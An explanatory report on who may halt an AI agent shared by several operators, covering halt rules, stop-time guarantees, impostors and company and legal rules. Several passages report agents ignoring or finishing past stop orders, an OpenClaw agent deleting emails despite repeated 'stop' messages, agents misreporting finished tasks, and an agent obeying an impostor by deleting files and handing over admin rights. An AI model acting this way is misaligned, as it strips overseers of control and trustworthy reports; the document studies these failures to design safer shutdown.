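# Interruptibility and emergency shutdown of AI agents that serve several operators at once

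## Why several operators make stopping an agent harder

An AI agent is a computer system that plans a task and carries it out with little human involvement. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies stop dangerous machinery, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their direct access to tools. An agent can run code, change files, browse the web and call outside services, while a chatbot can only describe these actions. In most current agents, a large language model does the planning, and conventional software around it stores the passwords and carries out the actions the model requests. For example, when the task is to send an email, the model produces a request and the surrounding software sends the email.

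Interruptibility means that people can stop an agent while it works. When an agent has one owner, a good switch may not be enough, because a capable agent may work against it, but everyone knows who is entitled to press it. Many agents have no single owner. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how autonomous language-model systems fail, lists the developer, the deploying organisation and the end user among those who may have a claim on one agent's behaviour, and their interests may conflict. Researchers call each of these parties a "principal". A plainer word is "operator", meaning a person or organisation entitled to give the agent orders.

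Current models do not handle several operators especially well. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how developers train them. Training conversations normally have one slot for "the user", so when three people write to the same agent, the software puts all their messages in that slot, labelled by name. Yang and colleagues gave 26 models sets of requests from simulated colleagues of different rank. In one example, a chief executive orders a stop to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue it. Nearly every model carried out its instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%. Some newer models lost less. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and the freely downloadable GLM-5.3, which had the best average across all the tests, fell from 94.2%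 to 91.2%. The tests used office requests that a model answered in a single turn, and did not include an emergency stop. Accuracy of 91% is decent for office requests but far too low for an emergency stop.

### Halts, takeovers and routine actions

The orders that operators give an agent differ mainly in what happens if they are delayed. A routine action is a requested action that can safely wait its turn, such as a backup or a software update. Most requests are for routine actions. An emergency halt (a halt, for short) is an order to stop acting at once and enter a safe state, whatever work is pending. In a safe state, the agent does nothing further and what it leaves behind does no harm. In a takeover, one operator seizes direct control from the agent or another operator.

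Halting an agent, unlike taking it over, leaves nobody in control, which is not always safe. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observe that a system that simply stops controlling a car or an aircraft may put people in great danger. They therefore treat shutdown as a special case of handoff, the transfer of control to humans or to other AI systems. Their working test for a safe shutdown is whether the system has reached a state "from which a human controller can proceed safely". They also warn, in a point that applies directly to shared agents, that a method for handing a car back to its driver may not work for an automated air traffic control system, because the humans who receive control may have to coordinate with one another.

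Stopping an agent also depends on its corrigibility, which is its disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or steering them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate operators, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. This distinction is fairly easy to draw with a single operator, but with several it depends on who may give which orders. Suppose only teams A and B may halt an agent, and team C tries to. The agent is right to keep running, but to team C it looks exactly like an agent that resists shutdown.

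### Where the question comes from

The question of who may stop a system that serves many parties goes back to Critch and Krueger, whose report lists 29 research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Until then, most safety research concerned one AI system and one person, or one institution united enough to count as a person. Critch and Krueger doubted that real systems would continue to have only one such operator. Once a powerful system works, outsiders have strong reasons to seek a share of control. Its builders may also split into factions, perhaps because they never quite expected to succeed and so never agreed on what to do with it.

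They also distinguish instructing a system from controlling it, which people need to do when the normal ways of understanding and instructing it have stopped working. They concede that pulling the plug could be called an instruction, interpreted by the laws of physics, but the plug can override the mouse, the keyboard and the microphone, so it deserves separate treatment.

Yang and colleagues describe the task of an agent with several operators as choosing the action a that maximises the weighted sum Σ wᵢUᵢ(a), where Uᵢ measures how well the action serves operator i and wᵢ is that operator's priority. Hard constraints rule some actions out altogether. If a halt were just another term in the sum, enough benefit to the other operators could outweigh it. A halt should therefore be a constraint, so that once it is valid, the agent can choose only actions that lead to the safe state.

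Critch and Krueger suggest that some systems might need the consensus of all their overseers to shut down, while others might let any one overseer order it alone. They don't choose between the two. These are the extremes of what one can call the halt rule, which states how many operators, and which ones, must agree before a halt takes effect.

Critch and Krueger's broader proposal, "shareable execution control," would give each party control over some aspect of the system's running, so that all of them stay willing to let it run. They compare it to a hiring committee, where one member's strong objection is usually enough to reject a candidate. The idea could also be used diplomatically. An institute worried about a rival's risk-taking could give the rival some control over the institute's own use of a technology, in exchange for the same in return. The simplest version is a computer that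 runs only after several people have typed in their passwords. Since a purely cryptographic lock could be hacked, Critch and Krueger also consider dividing the physical components among the parties.

If the parties doubt that the system is working properly, or disagree about it, they may stop it so often that it is no longer worth sharing. Where a society depends on a system, anyone who can stop it can also threaten to stop it, and Critch and Krueger warn that a malicious actor with access to the mechanism could easily abuse that power. They would give access only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and make it revocable. They also argue that the danger is a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would do widespread harm. This seems right, and it applies at small scale too. The leverage gained by threatening to halt an agent is roughly proportional to the damage the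 halt would do, so every improvement to the safe state weakens the threat.

Lawmakers have not settled who may stop an agent that serves several operators. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar, but, as Perez points out, it leaves open who may order the stop. Perez calls the missing piece "interruption authority", which covers who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection.

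Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that stayed in the analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible in principle but never came, the cases involving agents and physical machines mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system. In cases such as deepfakes and biased risk scores, some means usually existed, but nobody had clear authority to use it. The incidents cover many kinds of AI, so the 80% figure does not estimate how often shared agents go unstopped. However, an agent with three operators could easily lack both the technical means for a stop and a person with clear authority to order one.

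### Why "eventually" is too weak

Once the operators have agreed on a halt rule, the builder still has to decide exactly what to promise them. The promise "If you order a halt, the agent will stop" is nearly worthless, for a reason that comes from the theory of concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once.

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties one might prove about a multiprocess program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. ("Safety" here is a technical term and need not involve danger.) In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. One safety property is that no message ever goes into a full buffer, and this holds even if the computer runs only one of the processes forever. To prove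 a liveness property, Lamport has to assume that the computer gives every process a turn.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of such runs. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning σᵢ that no continuation β can repair:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

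P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α can still turn out well:

for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

A safety violation happens at an identifiable moment, but a liveness violation never does. "Every halt eventually takes effect" is a liveness property, so no log, alarm or inspector could ever show that an agent has violated it. If someone orders a halt at noon and the agent is still deleting records at six, it has not yet violated the property, because it might stop at seven. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates the definitions in connection with monitoring: a finite record can definitely refute a safety property, whereas any finite record could still continue in a way that satisfies a liveness property.

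Adding a deadline to the halt requirement makes it a safety property, even though it demands that something happen. If the rule is "every halt takes effect within 30 seconds", anyone with a clock and a log can detect a violation as soon as the 30 seconds are up. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) makes the same point about software generally, saying that people care about getting a result within two seconds and that "eventually" is not much use to them.

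A promise to stop within a fixed time is also strictly stronger than a promise to stop eventually. Any agent that keeps the first promise also keeps the second. But an agent that took one minute to halt the first time, two minutes the next and four the time after, and kept doubling, would always stop eventually yet exceed any fixed limit after enough halts. The builder has to state the stop time in advance, which is the longest time from an authorised halt order to the safe state.

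*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* observes that code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification. An agent that never starts work is already in the safe state, so it would never fail to halt. Operators therefore also need a promise that routine actions get done, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a builder can always state the two requirements separately and check each by its own methods.

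These results are about programs in general. The definitions also apply to AI agents, since they deal only with sequences of states, but the proofs are harder to apply. Lamport's method goes through a program's flowchart step by step, and nobody has a flowchart for what a language model will do next. A builder who wants a guarantee must base it on the conventional software that executes the model's output. Perez notes that this software will stop when someone revokes a credential or cuts a connection, whatever the model produces. The builder must also know how long the slowest action can take, and must time it on a clock that the agent cannot tamper with.

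### Three teams and one agent

Suppose one company runs a maintenance agent for the database servers of teams A, B and C. The teams put their routine actions on a work queue, which consists of the list of waiting actions and the policy that orders them. A job takes ten minutes on average and the agent is busy 80% of the time, so it handles an average of 4.8 jobs an hour (0.8 × 60 / 10). Each job consists of many smaller actions, and the agent can stop between them. The longest action it cannot interrupt takes 20 seconds. For example, it cannot stop halfway through switching a database from its main server to the standby, because neither server would accept new data.

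For example, an agent that serves operators A, B and C may be moving B's customer records to a new machine when A discovers that the same job is deleting rows from A's tables. A orders a halt, but B objects because a half-finished move would take an evening to repair. C's only stake is that its own job is next.

Operators who share an agent need a rule for whose halt command counts. Operator A may see the damage the agent is doing, while operator B bears the losses from stopping it. If the rule requires B's consent, A keeps losing database rows while someone looks for B's on-call engineer. If any operator can halt the agent alone, operator C can stop everyone's work, or threaten to, whenever it dislikes its place in the queue. This is a small-scale version of Critch and Krueger's concern.

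Once a halt is valid, it must not wait for the current job to finish or for its turn in the work queue. A halt that takes effect between actions can have a stated stop time of 20 seconds, plus the time the order needs to travel along the halt channel (the path to whatever enforces it) and the time the agent needs to settle into the safe state. A halt that waits for the job to end can't have a stated stop time, because ten minutes is only the average job length and some jobs run far longer. A halt that joins the work queue as another request is worse still, because the agent is busy four times out of five and other jobs may already be in line.

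When no one needs to stop the agent, turns, priorities and quotas determine which operator can use it. Mistakes in this scheduling usually do little harm, such as delaying Team C's work for an afternoon. They become serious if the halt relies on the same system, because a backlog or an exhausted quota then blocks the halt too. Team A may have used its whole weekly quota by Tuesday, but it must still be able to order the halt that saves its data.

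## Who may order a halt

When team A orders the shared maintenance agent to stop and team B objects, the halt rule determines whether the agent stops. The loosest of the four obvious rules lets any one operator halt the agent. A k-of-n rule requires k of the n operators to agree, such as two of three. Unanimity requires all of them to agree. Under ranked authority, the highest-ranked operator decides.

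All four can fail by letting the agent run through a real danger (a miss) or by stopping it when nothing is wrong (a wrongful halt). Requiring more operators to agree reduces wrongful halts but increases misses. The size of each effect is easy to calculate if the operators decide independently, but they often don't.

### Misses and wrongful halts

Suppose that each operator misses a real danger with probability m and, when there is no danger, orders a halt anyway with probability f. With n independent operators, a k-of-n rule misses a danger when fewer than k of them notice it, and halts wrongly when at least k of them raise a false alarm:

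P(miss) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − m)ʲ mⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to k − 1

P(wrongful halt) = Σ C(n, j) fʲ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j operators out of n. Take three operators with m = 0.3 and f = 0.01, which are illustrative values, not measurements. If any one of them can halt the agent, a danger goes unstopped only when all three miss it, so the miss rate is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Under unanimity, all three have to notice the danger, which happens 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, so the miss rate is 65.7%.

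| Halt rule | Misses a real danger | Halts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 0.03% |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.0001% |
| Highest-ranked operator decides | 30% | 1% |

Requiring operators to agree unanimously before a halt makes them more likely to miss dangers. When three equally competent operators must all agree, the miss rate is more than double that of a single operator deciding alone.

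Under ranked authority, halt decisions are exactly as good as the highest-ranked operator's judgment. A common variant lets anyone halt the agent but lets the highest-ranked operator cancel the halt. If that operator cancels whenever they see no danger, the miss rate returns to 30%. The variant helps only if the halt prompts them to check more carefully than they otherwise would have.

The choice between any-one and two-of-three depends on the stakes. Let p be the share of occasions on which there is a real danger, L the cost of missing one, and W the cost of a wrongful halt. Moving from two-of-three to any-one removes 18.9 percentage points of misses and adds 2.94 points of wrongful halts, so it pays when

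0.189 pL > 0.0294 (1 − p)W.

If one occasion in 100 is dangerous, the any-one rule is better only when a miss does more than about 15 times as much harm as a wrongful halt. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the threshold is about 155 times. For the three teams, the harm from a miss (L) might be a table of lost customer records and the harm from a wrongful halt (W) an evening of repair work, and it's not obvious whether L is large enough relative to W to meet the threshold. But the builder can partly control W. If the agent can pause cleanly and pick up where it left off, a wrongful halt wastes only minutes, and the any-one rule is clearly better.

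The any-one rule would also cause many wrongful halts, which the formula doesn't show. If one occasion in 1,000 is dangerous, the three operators would order about 30 wrongful halts for every justified one. Under two-of-three, about 72% of halts would be justified. People who have had 30 false alarms tend to discount the next one, so m would probably rise above 0.3.

### When operators don't judge independently

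The best-known reason to doubt independence is the bystander effect. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to someone who seemed to be having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four others.

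If these rates held for real groups of independent listeners, the chance that nobody helps would be 15% with one listener, 0.38² = 14% with two, and 0.69⁵ = 16% with five, so adding listeners would barely change the chance of help. Sharing a halt button could have the same effect. If it raised each operator's miss rate from 30% to 67%, three operators with an any-one rule would miss as many dangers as one operator alone.

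Perez describes an escalator at a station near Boston that trapped a man by his clothing in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator caught someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents can't show that the campaign worked, but they fit the idea that people act sooner when they know they are allowed to press the button. Bystanders don't always fail to act, though. Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

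Operators may also hesitate because a wrongful halt will count against them. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal veto over military uses of AI research, and protection from retaliation for anyone who uses the veto. Such protection seems a sensible addition to any halt rule. The paper's model of diffused responsibility is weaker support. With six actors, it makes only 13% of responsibility enforceable without a veto and 100% with one, but the 100% is an assumption built into the model.

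Shared information also undermines independence. If a shared dashboard leads all three operators to the same judgement on half of all occasions, the any-one rule misses 16.4% of dangers instead of 2.7%, and the two-of-three rule halts wrongly 0.5% of the time instead of 0.03%.

In 2014, staff at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed several high-pressure alarms to a familiar, harmless fault. A gas release killed four workers. A fourth or fifth person in the control room, with the same display and the same history of nuisance alarms, would probably have made the same mistake.

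The dashboard may depend on what the AI agent reports about itself. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week exercise in which 20 researchers worked with, and sometimes attacked, language-model agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task, but the state of the system contradicted the report. Three operators who rely on such reports are all relying on the same source, so at least one should monitor something the agent doesn't write, such as the database's own log.

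Even honest operators with separate information are subject to the "unilateralist's curse", which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in a 2016 paper of that name. When each member of a group can act alone on behalf of everyone, the group acts whenever its most optimistic member thinks the action worthwhile. Larger groups are more likely to include someone who has badly overestimated the benefits. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out that the same thing happens when any member can spoil a joint project. Under the any-one rule, an operator can do this by ordering a halt.

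Suppose a halt would leave the group worse off by one unit, and each operator's estimate of the halt's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single operator then wrongly favours the halt 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is 40% with three operators and 58% with five.

Requiring unanimity for a halt reverses the unilateralist's curse rather than removing it. The agent runs for as long as any one operator wants it to, so the least worried operator decides. A k-of-n rule moves the decision towards the middle of the group, which is the best argument for requiring two of three operators to agree.

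Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that members pool what they know, defer to a group decision, or act alone less readily than their private judgement suggests. The first two take time, which is scarce when an agent is deleting records. Operators can have the discussion in advance and agree on the grounds for a halt, such as any unexplained deletion in an operator's own tables. This works best when the operators want roughly the same thing, and it won't restrain team C if C is halting the agent out of spite.

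### How long it takes to get permission

The calculations so far cover only whether a halt happens. In an emergency, the time operators take to authorise it also matters, and the best data on this come from finance. Decentralised protocols are financial programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Many have an emergency pause, and their users often argue about who should control it.

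In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. An emergency mechanism could in principle have helped in 601 of them, which accounted for $9.6 billion in losses. Somebody used such a mechanism in 130 incidents. For 52 cases, they verified the timing, the outcome and who had acted.

| Who had the authority | Cases | Typical time to contain | Containment success |
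|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of key holders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| A delegated council | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A community vote | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

The five votes mostly concerned recovery after somebody else had already contained the attack, so the last column doesn't make a case for voting. When thieves stole $220 million from the Cetus exchange in May 2025, for example, the companies and individuals running the underlying network first froze $162 million of it. The vote that followed, with 90.9% in favour, authorised returning the frozen money. Elem and Talmon call the delegated council the "sweet spot", but nine cases are weak evidence for that. Their "key holders" category also combines groups in which one key is enough with groups in which several holders must sign, so the data can't separate any-one from k-of-n.

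The times are more informative, because the differences are so large. Elem and Talmon model the expected cost of an emergency mechanism as

standing cost + Σ Pr(h) × (time to contain × damage rate of h + disruption),

summed over the possible kinds of incident h. The standing cost is the loss of trust from having the power at all, even if nobody ever uses it. The damage term grows with every minute of deliberation.

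The maintenance agent's 20-second stop time starts only once the halt order is valid. If the halt rule requires a second team's consent and it takes half an hour to find someone, getting permission takes 90 times as long as stopping. An AI agent's operators might get approval faster than blockchain teams, since they can keep people on call and have software collect the approvals. But an agent can do a lot in a minute. Some blockchain attacks are complete within a single transaction, which is too fast for any halt that needs human approval.

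Liqwid, one protocol in the study, has two rules for halting. If its price data fail, its core team can stop a central part of the system within 5 to 15 minutes with a single signature. A separate pause needs four signatures from a group of guardians. Having two rules seems better than looking for one that suits every emergency.

### When nobody has the authority

Most AI systems have no written halt rule. Of the 1,213 incidents in Perez's study, 241 involved a stop, and only 32 of those came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The other 209 came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

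In all 972 cases where the system was not stopped, a stop was possible in principle. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, nobody had put a way to stop it in place. According to the coding, 506 of these lacked the legal or institutional authority, and 126 lacked the technology. One example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it.

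These are judgements about what might have happened, and the two models that coded the incidents agreed on them only 60% of the time. Perez also changed 5 of 24 codings on which the models had agreed. The four-to-one ratio is therefore rough, and it doesn't hold for agents and physical machines.

### Short halts for the few, long halts for the many

The rules considered so far give a halt the same force whoever orders it. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes instead that the length of a halt should depend on who is behind it. The proposal covers software that runs traffic lights, power distribution and the heating of public buildings, and it has three levels:

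- Duty engineers may stop the software for up to 4 hours if there is an immediate risk to safety. They must log the stop, and a review follows.
- A designated city official may pause it for up to 72 hours if measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality cross agreed thresholds.
- A standing board that includes community representatives may impose a hold of up to 30 days for serious, persistent or systemic harm. The board must give public notice and require a plan to fix the problem.

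Meanwhile the system runs on a simpler fallback that engineers have tested beforehand, such as fixed traffic-light timings with a pedestrian phase in every cycle.

Mushkani tested the idea in simulations with synthetic data. In the traffic simulation, the median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, and the average vehicle lost 6 seconds. In a simulated power shortage without the override, protected customers (people with medical or accessibility needs) lost 5.61 times as much electricity as others, relative to their demand. With the override, the ratio fell to 0.69 and the total shortfall stayed the same. But in the power simulation, software triggered the override when a measurement crossed a threshold. The results show that the fallbacks work as intended, but not whether engineers, officials and citizens would use their powers well.

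Under the same principle, any of the three teams could halt the agent for an hour, but keeping it halted longer would require a second team. With the error rates used earlier, the teams would halt the agent immediately in 97.3% of dangerous cases, and wrongful halts longer than an hour would happen only 0.03% of the time.

Exactly one operator notices the danger in 18.9% of dangerous situations. In those cases, an agent that resumed automatically after an hour would immediately start doing harm again. The agent should therefore stay halted when the hour ends until the teams decide what to do, and a separate rule should specify who may restart it.

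The right to order a halt shouldn't lapse. Balancer, a blockchain exchange, made its power to pause some trading pools expire, to reassure users that nobody could interfere with the pools forever. Elem and Talmon report that when an attack came in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools but could do nothing for the older ones, where that power had expired.

Railways divide the authority to stop a train by place instead of time. Perez describes how a modern passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, where a stop could strand people in a tunnel, it only alerts the driver, who chooses where to stop.

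When an operator's halt order goes to someone else for a decision, the operator should at least learn immediately that the order has arrived. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm, saw no response, and could not open the doors. About 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

### Impostors and abusers

A halt rule specifies a number of operators, but the system that enforces it usually counts passwords or keys, and the two numbers can differ. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers a method for checking this. The analyst lists every way an action could come about, including password resets, software updates and maintenance modes, and records which independent parties must take part in each, counting everything under common control as one party. The smallest sets of parties on the list show who really has the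 power to make the action happen.

One of their examples is a payment that needs two approvals out of three. If all three approvers recover lost passwords through the same service, whoever controls that service can approve the payment alone, even though the written rule still requires two approvers.

Wu and colleagues work for a security company, and their payments example is hypothetical, but the same reasoning and arithmetic apply to halts. If an attacker has a 1% chance of capturing each operator's account, and the accounts are independent, the chance of capturing two of three is 0.03%. If the accounts share a recovery service that the attacker also has a 1% chance of capturing, that chance rises above 1%, more than 30 times higher. Whoever controls the service can also lock out all three operators, so that nobody can halt the agent. It therefore makes sense to analyze separately who can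 cause a halt and who can prevent one.

When a halt needs no proof of identity, anyone who can send the signal can stop the system. On Poland's railways, the radio-stop signal is a short series of tones on an analogue frequency, and any train that receives it brakes automatically. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* ("The Cheap Radio Hack That Disrupted Poland's Railway System") that saboteurs broadcast the tones in August 2023 and stopped more than 20 trains. The equipment was cheap and the tones were public knowledge. Nobody was hurt, and services resumed within hours.

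This design is defensible, though it's easy to call it a blunder. If a stop signal needs no password, a forgotten password can't prevent a halt. That suits a system in which stopping is fairly safe and failing to stop can kill people.

*Agents of Chaos* reports that AI agents complied with people who were not their owners and that impostors could fool them about identity. Some incidents ended in a partial takeover of the system. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges. The study covers 11 selected cases, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

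That agent obeyed three orders that deserve very different levels of suspicion. A false order to shut down wastes some working time, if the safe state is a good one. Deleting files may be irreversible, and handing over privileges gives the impostor control of everything else. An order to halt can therefore require weaker proof of identity than a takeover or a restart. The conventional software around the model should check identity in each case, so that the agent doesn't have to guess from a name and a tone of voice.

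Genuine operators can also abuse a halt. The British train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Railways have fined people for misuse since the first alarms.

Washington's transit authority avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators, for fear of pranksters, until a rider was strangled by clothing caught in one. Making a stop control harder to find is a poor way to prevent abuse because it also hinders people who need it. A better option for a shared agent is to give each operator a separate key, so that the log shows who ordered each halt and the other operators can ask for an explanation afterwards.

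### What companies and the law prescribe

AI developers publish documents that set out whom their models should obey. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models puts Anthropic first, then the businesses that build products on Claude, then the people who use those products. (Anthropic reserves the word "operator" for the businesses.) The order isn't absolute, since users keep some protections that a business can't remove. A business may also give different users authority over different matters, such as design and spending, which is close to what the three teams need.

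Under the constitution, Claude should not undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to correct it or shut it down, although it may object openly. Anthropic's official decision-making is final on such questions. Claude should be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic, but it should examine requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to be careful. A request to halt is about as careful as a request can be, so this guidance is consistent with the case for requiring less proof before obeying one.

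The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's, then the user's. Under the spec, a model may not make avoiding shutdown a goal of its own. A model working autonomously must have a time at which it stops unless an authorised person renews its permission.

The Model Spec also states that when two instructions of equal rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. This is sensible when one person changes their mind, but alarming when three teams all count as "the user", because, read literally, the rule lets team B cancel team A's order to stop by typing "carry on".

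Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's report, "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. This ranking of aims would not settle what an agent should do when one human wants it to stop and another wants it to continue.

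All three documents concern how a model should behave, not what the companies commit to do themselves. Perez compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running.

The law is not much more specific. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. The EU's AI Act goes further than most, and its Article 14 places the stop-button requirement on the company that supplies the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use when it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk.

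The two articles don't say who may order a stop, how much evidence that person needs, or what follows if the stop was a mistake or came too late. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, Article 14 normally requires at least two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. No similar rule covers a disagreement about whether to stop a system.

Sharing an agent widens the gap. If A, B and C were separate companies using one high-risk agent, each could be a deployer with its own duty to suspend, but that duty would cover only its own use of the system. Company A could suspend its use, as Article 26 requires, and the agent could keep deleting A's records while working for B. To prevent that, the three companies would have to write a halt rule into their contract.

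## How a halt reaches a running agent and takes effect

Once a halt satisfies the halt rule, the order still has to reach the software that runs the agent, and the agent has to stop. Suppose any one of the three teams may halt the maintenance agent, and an engineer on team A sees rows disappearing and presses the halt button. The button sends an order, signed with team A's key, along the halt channel. The program that carries out the model's requests checks the signature and starts no new actions. If an action is already under way and can't be interrupted, the program lets it finish. The program then brings the agent to its safe state by undoing any half-written batch of records, releasing the locks that keep other programs out of the tables, and recording where the work stopped.

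The stop time is the sum of these delays:

stop time = delivery time + longest uninterruptible action + time to reach the safe state.

If delivery (including the signature check) takes at most 1 second, the longest uninterruptible action, a database switch, takes 20 seconds, and tidying up takes 5 seconds, the stop time is 1 + 20 + 5 = 26 seconds. Every term has to be a maximum, not an average. A faster network could save at most one second, so a builder who wants a shorter stop time should work on the database switch.

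The formula has no term for the language model, so it holds only if the program acts on the halt without waiting for the model. The model might take a minute to reply and then continue working despite the halt.

### Asking the agent to stop

Many people's first instinct is to tell the agent to stop in their usual chat window. Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, tried this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Her instruction to wait got lost, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

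Yue's screenshot, which Willison (2026) transcribed, shows her ordering the agent three times to stop, about a minute apart, from 6:01 pm. She wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut it down there. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, but the next compaction could erase that promise too.

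It is unclear how many emails Yue lost. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

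Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why three later messages failed to stop it. The software most likely passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. Version 2026.2.24 of OpenClaw added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run, though its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) don't mention the incident. The current help page, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, lists all three of Yue's phrases.

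This is an improvement, because conventional software now recognises the order without relying on the model. But the phrase has to be the whole message. Someone who types "stop, you're deleting the wrong table" has probably just sent the model a comment, which by default it receives at its next turn. A halt button avoids this problem.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested under controlled conditions whether agents stop when asked. The test used a "Recuse Signal", a standard line of text that a server uses to ask an AI agent to stay away or stop work. The agent can ignore this signal, just as search engines can ignore a robots.txt file, which websites use to ask them not to visit certain pages.

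Many agents complied when asked not to start. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 of their trials, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. A fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, mostly failed to register the notice. Stopping agents that had already started was harder. Munirathinam had agents check a server's health by reading its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, then write a summary. After the first or second command, the agent was sent a halt notice instructing it to issue no further commands and report back. The notice appeared either in the output of the agent's command or as a message in the conversation.

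| Where the halt appeared | Model | Acknowledged it | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command output | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Conversation | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Command output (later run) | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Command output (later run) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the first two rows, none of the 40 halts worked. After the halt, the agents ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was nearly all that remained of the job. Without a halt, both these agents and Gemini always finished, so Gemini's 80% reflects compliance with the halt.

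Agents have some reason to ignore a halt in command output, since attackers plant false instructions there. That doesn't explain the second row, where the agents acknowledged the halt every time, usually after finishing the work. Munirathinam notes that they may have been finishing a short, harmless task rather than defying the order. But if an agent is deleting records, two or three more commands could do all the damage.

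GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current agents. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models in October 2026. They inserted a stop request at various points in recorded agent sessions and noted what each model did next. The sessions came from software repairs, command-line tasks and real developers' conversations with a coding agent. In the main tests, the model knew which operator to trust and could ask the surrounding software to check the request's signature.

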